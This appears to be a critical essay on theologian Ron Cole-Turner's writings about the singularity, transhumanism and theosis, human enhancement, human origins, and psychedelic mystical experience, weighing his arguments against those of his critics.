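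Lindsey and Kurzweil differ mainly over who brings the changes about. In Lindsey's account God does, having been there from the beginning, and human beings hardly matter. In Kurzweil's, people start the process by building the machines, and something like a god appears only at the end. Cole-Turner warns against exaggerating this contrast, because Kurzweil's account also shrinks the human role once superhuman intelligence takes over. He asks whether we could still call it "our intelligence", or whether we would merely have launched it and be "no longer needed or wanted".

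Cole-Turner is less careful with Bell. He first reports Bell's belief that God looks for human partners in "taking the world somewhere", but later groups Bell with Warren as someone who thinks our choices decide only our personal destinies. The slip matters because the view he first attributes to Bell is close to the one he would defend in 2015.

Lindsey counted about forty years from the founding of Israel in 1948, which put the end around 1988. Cole-Turner observes that when such a date passes, people may keep the general belief and revise the details. The first Christians expected the resurrection of all the dead within a few decades of Jesus' resurrection, and adjusted their beliefs when it did not happen. Cole-Turner sees the vaguer forecasts of Warren and Bell as another such adjustment, and leaves open whether believers in the singularity will have to make one too.

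The comparison with Lindsey may help to explain why the singularity appeals to people in a culture that has long expected the end of the world, and it is a good reason to distrust precise dates. But it cannot show that the forecast is false. Climate scientists also predict large changes in stages and within a lifetime, and nobody should dismiss them because Lindsey was wrong. A forecast's credibility depends on the reasons for it. Lindsey based his date on his interpretation of one saying of Jesus. The forecast of a singularity relies on a mechanism that the mathematician I. J. Good described in the 1960s, in which a machine more intelligent than any person designs a better machine. Researchers can check whether anything like this is happening, but Kurzweil's claims about the fate of the universe are much harder to check.

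Cole-Turner credits the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge with seeing a danger that few others saw. Vinge warned in 1993 that a superintelligent machine would not be humankind's "tool", any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Cole-Turner's subject is how people imagine the future, so he does not estimate how likely this danger is or consider how anyone might prevent it. He returned to Kurzweil in a later chapter, *Christian Transhumanism* (2017), again to compare two visions of a transformed cosmos.

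### Theosis and the thesis of 2015

In 2015 Cole-Turner published two different articles titled "Going beyond the Human: Christians and Other Transhumanists". The abstract of the one in the journal *Dialog* includes the statement "Transhumanism is a Christian concept". In that article he argues that Christians promised theosis first, that transhumanists made the promise secular by adding evolution and technological progress, and that Christians should critically take it back.

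Early theologians such as Irenaeus and Athanasius summed up theosis by saying that God became human so that human beings might become God. Cole-Turner explains in *Technology and Eschatology* that people remain creatures, distinct from God and from one another, but lose what separates them from God, above all their mortality. Eastern Christians have usually understood this as a change in human nature. Western Christians since Augustine have been warier of such language and have spoken more of forgiveness and moral renewal.

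The thesis is partly right as history, because the Christian hope is older than the modern movement. Around 1320 Dante invented the Italian verb *trasumanar*, "to pass beyond the human", for what happens to him in the *Paradiso* as he rises towards God. The English word "transhuman" first appeared in an 1814 translation of that poem, according to *The Daring and Disappointing Dreams of Transhumanism's Secular Eschatology*.

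But an old word is weak evidence of where a later movement got its ideas. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the best-known transhumanists, traces the movement to secular humanism and the Enlightenment. People also longed to escape death long before Christianity. And transhumanism developed mainly in the West, where Christians had said least about theosis.

A more likely connection is the Western hope of moral perfection, which John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, helped to revive in the eighteenth century. Cole-Turner notes that secular programs to improve human beings, including eugenics, echoed the optimism of these religious movements. In the 2011 volume, Michael Burdett suggested Francis Bacon, the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov and Teilhard as Christian forerunners, and Hubbard replied that three unconnected outliers do not make a tradition. Christianity was probably one of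 several influences on transhumanism.

Even if the history were entirely right, Christians would not necessarily have reason to want the idea back. In the second article (*Theology and Science*, 2015), Cole-Turner rejects transhumanism "in its usual form". Transhumanists expect technology to transform humanity, whereas Christians expect grace, God's undeserved goodness, to do it. God can work through technology, he says, "but it is always God's doing". This is stricter than his position in 2008, when he wrote that if technology makes us divine in any sense, God is the cause "equally with technology itself".

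The Orthodox theologian David Bentley Hart argued in 2005 that theosis and transhumanism are irreconcilable. He held that divine glory is already hidden in every person, including those a eugenicist would call defective, so nobody has to wait for a superior race to reach it. Cole-Turner thought Hart's position "perhaps a bit overstated". He contrasted it with the Mormon Transhumanist Association, whose members believe that God ordained science as one of the ways people become gods, though he expected them to remain a minority.

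Hart's concern for the individual is a serious problem for one passage in the *Dialog* article. In *Can Christian Ethics Save Transhumanism?*, Miller (2022) quotes Cole-Turner as writing that neither the human individual nor the human species "has lasting cosmic significance", and that our lineage is special because the cosmos became conscious in it. Miller, who runs an organization for Christian apologetics, asks what would then protect people from dangerous experiments that might benefit a later species. It is a good question, and the passage is hard to reconcile with Cole-Turner's 2017 chapter, where individual immortality is one of the three main themes.

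Miller goes too far, however, when he concludes that Cole-Turner has replaced salvation from sin with the salvation of the species through technology. In *Theology and Science* Cole-Turner had argued that only God's grace brings about the change. Most Christians could accept another line that Miller quotes, "a humanity that cannot be changed cannot be redeemed".

Kornu (2024), in *The Pilgrim's Progress or Regress?*, makes a more careful case against him. Kornu, a physician, thinks that transhumanists strive endlessly for power over nature, whereas people seeking theosis must receive it, as in prayer, where one makes an effort and then waits. He also objects to Cole-Turner's 2022 chapter, "Steps Toward a Theology of Christian Transhumanism", which follows the fourth-century bishop Gregory of Nyssa in arguing that because God is infinite, human growth towards God has no final goal. Kornu takes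 this to mean that technological progress and progress towards God are the same thing. Cole-Turner's argument does not imply that, because Gregory meant growth in virtue, and a person could acquire ever better memory implants without becoming kinder. But Cole-Turner does need some way to distinguish the two kinds of progress.

### Therapy, enhancement and self-emptying

Cole-Turner thinks the distinction between therapy, which restores normal health, and enhancement cannot settle moral questions, though many ethicists would start with it. He discussed it in April 2017 on the Christian Transhumanist Podcast, whose host, Micah Redding, is also the main spokesman of the Christian Transhumanist Association. In the episode notes (Redding and Cole-Turner, 2017, *Ron Cole-Turner & The Theology of Transformation*), he compares therapy to redemption, in which God restores what people have lost, and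 enhancement to glorification, in which God raises them far above where they began. Christians hope for both, so they cannot condemn a change merely because it goes beyond what is normal. He adds that the "normal" state may never have existed.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Christianity forbids all improvement. It does less to show that people may improve themselves, since glorification is something God does to them. The theologian Brian Brock wants to keep the distinction, though he admits it is hard to defend. He thinks part of being human is discovering the limits of being a creature, and that the distinction can help people resist the message that they must become "better" rather than just well.

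Cole-Turner instead asks what the change is for. In the 2017 chapter he says that Christian transhumanism is more profound than the secular kind because Christians renounce self-enhancement to serve God's purposes for the cosmos. He developed this idea in *"Theosis" and Human Enhancement* (2018). He argues that enhancement technologies tend to feed the desire to expand the self, but becoming like God means becoming like a God who gives himself away in love, a self-emptying that theologians call *kenosis*. He concludes that if theosis defines the Christian life, using enhancement technology is "largely a matter of indifference".

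The International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican, has since drawn a similar contrast. According to Catholic World Report's *Incarnate Transcendence in an Age of Transhumanist Counterfeits* (2026), the commission distinguishes the illusory path of making oneself divine from theosis through grace and self-sacrifice.

The 2018 argument answers Kornu's worry about selfish striving, but it undercuts much of the 2015 thesis. If Christians can become like God equally well with or without enhancement, technology has no special part in making them holy. Cole-Turner could reply that technology may still have a part in what God does for the rest of creation, and he seems to have taken this direction in a 2022 chapter. According to Peters's summary in *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity* (2024), Cole-Turner argues there that God's transforming presence always reaches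 creation through creation itself, and that technology belongs to creation.

The appeal to self-emptying is most useful as practical guidance for individuals. A doctor considering a drug to stay alert can ask whether she wants it for her patients or for her career. The appeal gives little help to a regulator deciding whether to license the drug, or to parents choosing for a child not yet born. Cole-Turner's six conditions for embryo research had been much more definite. He and Steve Donaldson did take the question to congregations in their 2018 collection. According to the publisher's description, they ask how technological enhancement differs from the traditional kind, and which spiritual practices might help Christians live with technology without adopting its values.

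In his 2022 chapter, Cole-Turner also praised the work of the Christian Transhumanist Association. *From San Junipero to Eternity?* points out that the association's members expect God to renew the body. Waters's complaint about contempt for the body therefore does not apply to them.

Peters likes the association's aims too, but he thinks its name may be an oxymoron. The phrase "Christian transhumanism" puts the emphasis on transhumanism, and the people who built that movement were secular and often hostile to religion. He prefers "transhumanist Christianity", in which Christians would decide what to take from the movement. They would thank God for human creativity, treat technology only as a means, and remember that longer lives and better brains do not cure sin.

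This disagreement is partly about the word "transhumanism". Cole-Turner traces it to Dante, so he sees no reason to let secular transhumanists define it, and he too wants Christians to choose critically. But Peters's point about sin is substantive. A cruel person who lived for 500 years would have more time to be cruel, and an uploaded mind could keep its resentments. By 2018 Cole-Turner would presumably have agreed, since he no longer expected enhancement to make anyone more like God.

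## Human origins and psychedelic experience

### The end of Adam and Eve

Since about 2006, Cole-Turner had been looking for a single Christian story of humanity that covered both its beginning and its end. His work on theosis and enhancement was about the end. In *The End of Adam and Eve* (2016), he argues that Christians need a different account of the beginning from the traditional story of Adam and Eve.

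He explained why in March 2018 at the Graduate Theological Union (GTU) in Berkeley, California. From the mid-1990s, leading scientists held that *Homo sapiens* appeared about 200,000 years ago, spread from Africa and replaced every other kind of human. GTU's *Theologian Considers Human Origins in Light of Recent Scientific Discoveries* (2018) reports that Cole-Turner described a messier history, in which several human lineages lived at the same time, diverged and later interbred, and modern people emerged through many small changes over a longer period.

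Much of the evidence is recent. Laboratories can now read DNA from ancient bones, and newly discovered species such as *Homo naledi* suggest that several lineages overlapped. Neanderthal tools and artefacts also cast doubt on the idea that a cultural "big bang" set our ancestors apart. In his abstract for *New Perspectives on Human Origins* (2018), from the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences, Cole-Turner adds that the newest finds give more detail but make even the term *Homo sapiens* harder to define. A population that changes this gradually has no obvious first couple, since any pair would have had parents very like themselves and neighbours with whom their children could have had children.

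In his article *New Perspectives on Human Origins* (2020), Cole-Turner argues that this history challenges three Christian doctrines. The first is that human beings are unique because God made them in his image. But if our ancestors had children with Neanderthals, it is hard to say where the category "human" begins. The second is that people are fallen and need redemption, which requires a new explanation if Adam did not cause the fall. The third is that humanity is one family despite its diversity, which Christians have often explained by descent from one couple.

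His answer centres on the Incarnation. In Jesus, he says, God became part of this tangled lineage. According to Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, he had already argued in Geneva that the Incarnation unites humanity with itself as well as with Christ. On this view, human unity depends less on a shared ancestor than on what God is still bringing about, and the Incarnation completes a humanity that was never finished as well as undoing a fall. This is closer to Irenaeus, who thought creation began unfinished, than one would expect from a man who had called himself "an Augustinian without a Fall".

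Creationists think he gives up a doctrine essential to Christianity. The philosopher Garrett DeWeese had made the general case two years before the book, against evangelicals who were coming to accept evolution. In *Paul, Second Adam, and Theistic Evolution*, published in the *Christian Research Journal*, DeWeese (2014) argued that theology counts strongly against the idea that Adam and Eve descended from earlier creatures. The usual form of this argument relies on Paul, who wrote that sin and death came through Adam and that life comes through Christ. If Adam never existed, there seems to be no fall for Christ to repair.

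Cole-Turner would reply that the damage is real and only its explanation has changed. People inherit tendencies to do wrong from their evolutionary past, so everyone still needs redemption. This also helps explain how he could abandon Adam and still say that his work had strengthened his belief in creedal orthodoxy. The Nicene Creed says that Christ became human for our salvation but does not mention Adam. He told Pittsburgh Theological Seminary that "the Incarnation into evolving humanity provides a daring answer" to the question of the human story.

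That deals with the worry about redemption, but it worsens the problem of God's responsibility for evil. In the doctrine of the Fall, human beings are to blame for evil. If they were disordered before anyone sinned, the God who created them through evolution seems responsible. Cole-Turner's hope in a God who shares our suffering may console people, but it does not explain why God chose this way of making them.

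The science is also less decisive than the book's title suggests. Writing for the Henry Center, an evangelical research centre, in reply to critics, the computational biologist S. Joshua Swamidass argues that a recent Adam and Eve could be ancestors of everyone alive. His argument requires that other people lived outside the Garden and had children with the couple's descendants. Genetic evidence cannot rule out such a couple. But this Adam explains less than the traditional one, because the people outside the Garden would already have had the inherited tendencies that Cole-Turner describes.

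### Why a theologian turned to psychedelics

Cole-Turner became curious about psychedelics in 2006, long before he retired. That year, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that psilocybin, the active ingredient in "magic" mushrooms, could bring on mystical experiences. In *Entheogens, Mysticism, and Neuroscience*, Cole-Turner (2014) asked whether these experiences were the same in the brain as traditional mystical states, and whether they differed theologically. (An entheogen is a psychedelic that people take for religious purposes.) He also wrote the essay "Spiritual Enhancement", which Counterbalance lists among his works. One of his later articles on the new research appeared in a special issue that included papers on human enhancement.

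In *Psychedelic Mystical Experience* (2022), Cole-Turner takes up a challenge from the scholar of religion Huston Smith. In 1962 Smith was a guide in the Marsh Chapel experiment, in which Walter Pahnke gave psilocybin or a placebo to a group of mostly theology students. Two years later Smith compared scholars who dismissed psychedelic experiences to the theologians who refused to look through Galileo's telescope. Cole-Turner thinks scholars of religion have still not responded properly, although they now have much better evidence.

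*Psychedelics and Christian Faith*, published in January 2025, makes the case to a wider audience. Trials suggest that psychedelics can help with depression, addiction and other disorders, and they often produce intense spiritual experiences. Cole-Turner argues that modern theology has pushed spiritual experience aside as "mere subjectivity", too unreliable to teach anyone about God. He wants theologians to take it seriously again. He also wants churches to welcome people whose spiritual life began with a drug, and never to tell them to choose between their experience and their faith.

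Cole-Turner's charge against modern theology is too broad. It fits the Swiss theologian Karl Barth fairly well, but Friedrich Schleiermacher, often called the father of modern Protestant theology, based his system on religious feeling. Cole-Turner himself relies on the Catholic Karl Rahner, who predicted that the Christian of the future would be a mystic or would not exist.

### What the trials found

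Cole-Turner returns most often to the 2006 trial led by Roland Griffiths. The 36 volunteers had never taken a hallucinogen, and all regularly took part in religious or spiritual activities. Thirty of them took a high dose of psilocybin in one session and the stimulant methylphenidate (Ritalin) in another, without knowing which was which. The other six took Ritalin twice and then took psilocybin, knowing what it was.

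After psilocybin, 22 of the 36 volunteers had what the researchers called a "complete" mystical experience. A third rated the session the most spiritually significant experience of their lives, and another 38% put it in their top five. 79% said it had increased their well-being or life satisfaction at least moderately.

An experience counted as complete only if it scored highly in every category on a questionnaire, including unity, sacredness and the sense of going beyond time and space. Pahnke had set the threshold at 60% of the maximum, which Cole-Turner admits was somewhat arbitrary. The volunteers' religious interests probably mattered too. Cole-Turner cites a 2018 study that found that religious people, and people who took psychedelics with a religious purpose, reported stronger mystical experiences. A secular patient with depression might react differently.

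It is much less clear that the experience causes the medical benefit. In one pilot study, 12 of 15 smokers quit after taking psilocybin. Those with higher mystical scores were more likely to succeed, but the general intensity of the session made no significant difference. In 2022 Cole-Turner concluded that there was "no getting around the fact" that most psychedelic therapy requires an intense experience. But the pilot study had no comparison group, and a correlation cannot show that the experience was necessary. Some brains may respond more strongly to the drug, which could cause both the more striking experience and the better recovery. Some researchers think the benefit comes from changes in the connections between brain cells, and that patients might not need the experience.

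A year later, in *Soul-altering substances*, Cole-Turner (2023) was more cautious. He wrote that no one seemed to know how the experiences and the healing were connected, and called most of the therapies promising but unproven. He still expected American regulators to approve MDMA (ecstasy) for post-traumatic stress disorder soon, but they turned it down in August 2024. In *Psychedelic Integration and Spiritual Growth in a Christian Context*, Cole-Turner (2025) quotes a review of 34 studies on psychedelics and spiritual growth, which found that the specific role of mystical experiences in that growth "is still unclear".

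Cole-Turner was particularly interested in a trial with clergy run by Johns Hopkins and New York University, which began recruiting in 2015 and published its results ten years later. According to *Ancient Wisdom, Modern Questions* (2026), which he wrote with a colleague at the University of Toronto, 16 months later 96% of the participants still ranked the experience among the five most spiritually significant of their lives. For 42% it was the most profound experience they had ever had. The trial was small, with 29 people in an interim analysis and apparently 24 at the later follow-up. Participants had answered an advertisement for research on "Sacred Experience", so many probably hoped to have one.

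### Are these experiences Christian?

Cole-Turner does not think the researchers' questionnaire measures what Christians usually mean by mysticism. In *Psychedelic Mysticism and Christian Spirituality* (2024), he traces the questionnaire to the philosopher W. T. Stace, who thought of mystical experience as merging with a greater reality. Christian mystics more often describe the presence of someone who loves them and remains distinct from them. The current 30-item version uses "unity" three times and "fusion" once but never mentions love. It also concentrates on a few intense hours, whereas Christian writers care more about how a whole life changes.

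This is a good criticism, but it weakens his own case. If the questionnaire leaves out what is most Christian about mysticism, a high score is poor evidence that anyone has met the Christian God. Cole-Turner partly accepts this, saying that no experience, with or without drugs, can prove that God exists or provide information about God. But the book asks whether theology can learn something new from psychedelic science. If he is right about the limits of experience, theologians can use that science mainly to learn about human beings.

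Philosophers have raised a related problem, the "comforting delusion" objection, which is that psychedelics may make people feel better by leading them to believe something false. Psychedelics tend to move people away from the belief that only physical things exist, and Cole-Turner reports that those who move furthest also gain most in mental health. He refuses to say which beliefs are delusions, and cites the philosopher Jussi Jylkkä, who asks why anyone should assume from the start that nature is all there is. But Cole-Turner warns that people around a patient can make a theory seem more believable without giving any better reason for it.

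That warning also applies to churches. Cole-Turner thinks people remain unusually open to influence for weeks or months after a session, while the brain forms new cells and connections. He therefore suggests that churches host groups where people can discuss their experiences. A church could lend a room, as many do for Alcoholics Anonymous, or run a group that draws on Christian ideas. He insists that everyone choose freely whether to join. But people are least able to judge a new set of beliefs when they are most suggestible, so it would be safer to start by lending a room.

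He has also become more careful about the risks. In 2022 he dismissed a United Methodist warning about permanent psychiatric problems as "pure War on Drugs rhetoric". In his 2025 article he discusses the danger of psychosis early on, citing a review that found psychosis in 0.6% of participants in randomized trials. About 13% of people with psychosis brought on by psychedelics later developed schizophrenia. The Methodist warning was too sweeping, but the risk it described was real. He also says in the article that Christian support for people who have taken psychedelics is not a recommendation to take them.

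### The case against, and his reply

Joe Welker, a Presbyterian pastor in Vermont, used psychedelics for years and campaigned for them before turning against the movement. Writing in Christianity Today, he accepts that some medical uses may prove legitimate, but he thinks researchers have promoted their own spiritual beliefs and neglected the harms. His main religious objection is that people make idols of their experiences. He quotes the monk Thomas Merton, who told the writer Aldous Huxley that a mystical experience depends on God's freedom. Merton thought an experience that dependably follows from taking a drug cannot be truly mystical. Firebrand's *What Kind of Trip Do We Really Need?* similarly objects to the clergy trial because people in it sought to "experience God" through a drug.

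Cole-Turner had answered objections of this kind in 2023. He pointed out that Christian mystics often had their visions while fasting, feverish or at high altitude, all of which affect the brain. He would judge an experience by whether the person grows in faith, hope and love. *Ancient Wisdom, Modern Questions* adds that drugs, like fasting and prayer, do not produce grace. But fasting and prayer can prepare people to receive what God freely gives, and he and his co-author ask whether a drug might sometimes do the same. They know of no Orthodox theologian who has explicitly considered this, so they present the idea as their own inference from Orthodox teaching.

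The comparison with fasting shows that an experience can have a physical cause and still be real. But fasting rarely produces a vision on demand, whereas psilocybin gave most of the 2006 volunteers a mystical experience in an afternoon. Cole-Turner has a better reply in an image he uses elsewhere, of our brains screening us from "the sunbeam of the Spirit". A drug that removed the screen would no more give people power over God than opening a shutter gives them power over the sun. Still, this reply works only if the light is God, and Merton would want to know how anyone could tell.

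Judging by results is sensible, but most of the evidence is self-reported. The 2006 trial had stronger evidence than most because friends and relatives also rated the volunteers, and they noticed small improvements. Cole-Turner and his co-author cite the fourth-century monk Evagrius, who warned that vanity can look like spiritual progress. A priest's parishioners may therefore be better able than he is to judge whether he has become humbler.

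The 2026 article also warns that companies now sell spiritual experiences to customers who collect them as "tools for self-enhancement". In 2018 Cole-Turner called enhancement technology largely a matter of indifference to the Christian life. He thinks psilocybin matters more, because it might sometimes help a person notice God.
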